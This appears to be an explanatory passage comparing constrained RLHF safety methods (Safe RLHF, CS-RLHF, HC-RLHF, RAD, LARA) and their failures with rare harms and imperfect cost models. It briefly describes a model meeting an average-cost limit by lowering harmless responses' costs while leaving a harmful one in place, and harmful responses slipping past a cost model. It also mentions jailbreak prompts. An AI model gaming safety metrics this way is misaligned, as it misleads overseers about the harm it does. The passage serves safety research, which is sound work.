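Averaging can also hide a rare, severe failure. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50, the average is −0.49, which passes a limit of zero. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Safe RLHF in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, and list generated code, toxic replies and leaks of private data as areas where rare failures can be serious. A stricter limit on the average would reject this set of responses, but the model could meet it by lowering the cost of its harmless responses without fixing the harmful one.

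Limiting every possible response is impractical. As Li and colleagues note, the usual output function gives every available token (a word or part of a word) a positive probability. Any harmful response made of these tokens therefore has some chance of appearing, so no model that uses this function can strictly satisfy the limit. Developers can instead limit the probability of harm for each prompt, as Hounie and colleagues do with their minimum refusal rates, or check each response before the user sees it.

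### A fixed penalty on the violation

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit)

together with the usual KL penalty. They prove that without the KL term, a weight of at least R/ε keeps the violation at the optimum within ε, where R is the largest possible reward. For rewards between 0 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, the weight would have to be at least 100. The proof needs rewards that are never negative. If they range from −R to R, the required weight doubles.

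Ramirez and colleagues argue against fixed penalties, but they criticise weighted sums such as reward − ν × cost, not exact penalties on the violation like the one Pandit and colleagues use. The two teams still disagree about whether to fix the weight or let training find it. Pandit and colleagues chose the weight by trying several values. With λ = 30, all the generated responses met the safety threshold, but helpfulness dropped considerably.

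The training penalty also applies to the average cost, so the set of 100 responses with one disaster would incur no penalty. Pandit and colleagues say they avoided a limit on each response because it would make training brittle.

One method penalises individual responses at the time of use. The model generates ten candidates, and the software subtracts from each one's reward λ times the amount by which it exceeds the limit on harm, then picks the candidate with the highest result. If at least one candidate meets the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen response is guaranteed to exceed the limit by at most ε. More than 90% of the responses chosen this way were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. Generating ten candidates takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and the guarantee does not apply if every candidate is harmful.

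People compared responses from CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They found CS-RLHF more helpful in 51% of comparisons and less helpful in 43%, and more harmless in 58% and less harmless in 39%. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests as innocent ones, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, but CS-RLHF's own cost model did the scoring. CS-RLHF also used this new cost model in training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the penalty. Pandit and colleagues leave separating the two to future work.

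### Confidence that the average is low enough

A model's average cost on a sample of responses may be below the limit by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, the method is deliberately pessimistic and applies the limit to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. It then uses separate prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

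For the 100 responses with one disaster, the standard deviation is 5.1 and the 95% upper bound on the average is −0.49 + 1.66 × 5.1/√100 = 0.36, so the model fails a limit of zero. If a sample of 10,000 responses has the same proportions, the bound falls to −0.41 and the model passes, even though disasters are just as common, because the larger sample makes the average more certain.

In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. This is barely enough evidence that the true failure rate is below 10%, since a rate of 9.5% would still give 30 successes in a row about 5% of the time. Every model in these trials passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test catches models that break the limit. In a single run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

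GPT-4 also compared models trained with the two methods, based on LLaMA3.2-3B, on 100 prompts. It judged the HC-RLHF model more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30, and it judged the model more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29. The helpfulness result is fairly convincing, but the harmlessness result is close to what chance could produce. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and people who look for ways around a model's safety training will break that assumption.

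### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

Training can also address rare harm by looking at the worst responses separately. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. For the 100 responses above, the worst 5% have an average cost of (50 − 4)/5, or 9.2, which exceeds a limit of zero however harmless the other responses are. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that maximises the average reward over the worst fraction of responses to each prompt, after subtracting the KL penalty.

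In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu and colleagues constrain the whole distribution of costs with a method called RAD. It sorts the costs of the new and starting models from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher at any rank, but the constraint used in training counts only the improvements and requires their average to reach a stated level.

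Suppose the starting model's costs are −2, 0, 1 and 3, and the new model's are −6, −5, −1 and 8. The first three improve by 4, 5 and 2, so the average improvement is 11/4, or 2.75, with the fourth counted as zero. The new model therefore meets a required level of 2, even though the cost of its worst response has risen from 3 to 8. The paper's guarantee of lower risk at the required level holds only if no rank gets worse, which the team says is typically almost true by the end of training.

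RAD can also give more weight to high costs. The team tested several weightings on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with three random starts for each. The cost model classified responses to ordinary test prompts as safe or unsafe. GPT-4o-mini compared responses on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

| Model | Safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | Tie | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
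|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 11.5% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, worst responses only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

RAD with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, so constraining the whole distribution did not help by itself. The gains came from giving high costs more weight, and on HarmBench they were modest. The CVaR version lowered the cost of the worst responses, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, and it won fewer than half of the helpfulness comparisons. A developer who mainly fears rare disasters might still prefer it. With exponential weights, RAD was about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

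### Finding the multiplier more reliably

Pandit and colleagues also criticise multiplier methods because the guarantees for these methods may hold only on average over training steps. Li and colleagues' optimistic method addresses this. In each round, it makes trial updates to the model and multiplier, then uses the trial values to calculate the actual updates. In the earlier example where ordinary updates spiral away from the solution, this kind of correction halves the distance to the solution about every 140 steps.

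The final model provably converges to the solution if training can produce any distribution of responses. A real network is only guaranteed to get close, with a remaining error that depends on the network and on the accuracy of the estimates. This makes the multiplier method more stable, but the constraints still apply to average scores.

Developers can also choose the multiplier, λ, after training. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu and colleagues describe LARA, a method that leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. LARA samples responses to a small set of prompts and searches for the λ at which the estimated average cost meets the limit. In the three-response example, it would find a λ of about 0.45. It then generates several responses to each new prompt and picks the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. If developers change the limit,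 they only have to repeat the search for λ.

For a model based on Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave λ = 0.6. Smaller values violated the limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. On 1,024 test prompts, LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO, a method that retrains the model, and about as harmless, according to separate reward and cost models. Safe RLHF gave the best combination of the two qualities.

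### When the cost score is wrong

All these methods limit the score from a learned cost model, which is only a proxy for harm. In Dai and colleagues' final evaluation, the cost model identified the more harmful of two responses 70% of the time and classified individual responses correctly as safe or unsafe 86% of the time. A confidence bound on this score accounts for the limited number of test responses, but not for errors in the score itself.

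Training can make those errors matter more. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful and the cost model correctly classifies 43 of them as harmful. Training makes those 43 less likely, but it does not directly discourage the other 7, and it may make them more likely if they have high rewards. Dai and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting new human judgements of the current model's responses in each round and training the cost model on them.

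Errors in the other direction make a model less helpful. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words even in harmless responses. For example, it scored advice to call a locksmith as unsafe, apparently because the response mentioned picking a lock. Of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses, this cost model classified only 94 as safe. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model classified 786 as safe. Human experts agreed with 714 of those and judged the other 72 unsafe.

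The choice of judge can also change the result. In the LARA experiments, the learned models rated responses as far more harmful at λ = 0 than at λ = 0.6, while GPT-4o-mini gave similar ratings at both weights and at λ = 2. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge the two qualities, and recommend the learned models for checking the limit. That is plausible, but the result could also arise if the cost model responds to differences that have little to do with actual harm. Human ratings of the same responses would help distinguish these explanations.

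HC-RLHF, RAD and LARA all train their reward and cost models on human preferences from *BeaverTails* (2023), so these models may miss the same problems. Agreement between the cost models is therefore weak evidence that a response is harmless.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes training against the worst score within a chosen distance of the estimated score. This protects against errors up to that distance, but someone has to decide how large the errors might be. If the cost model misses a whole category of harm, the true score may be well outside the chosen distance.
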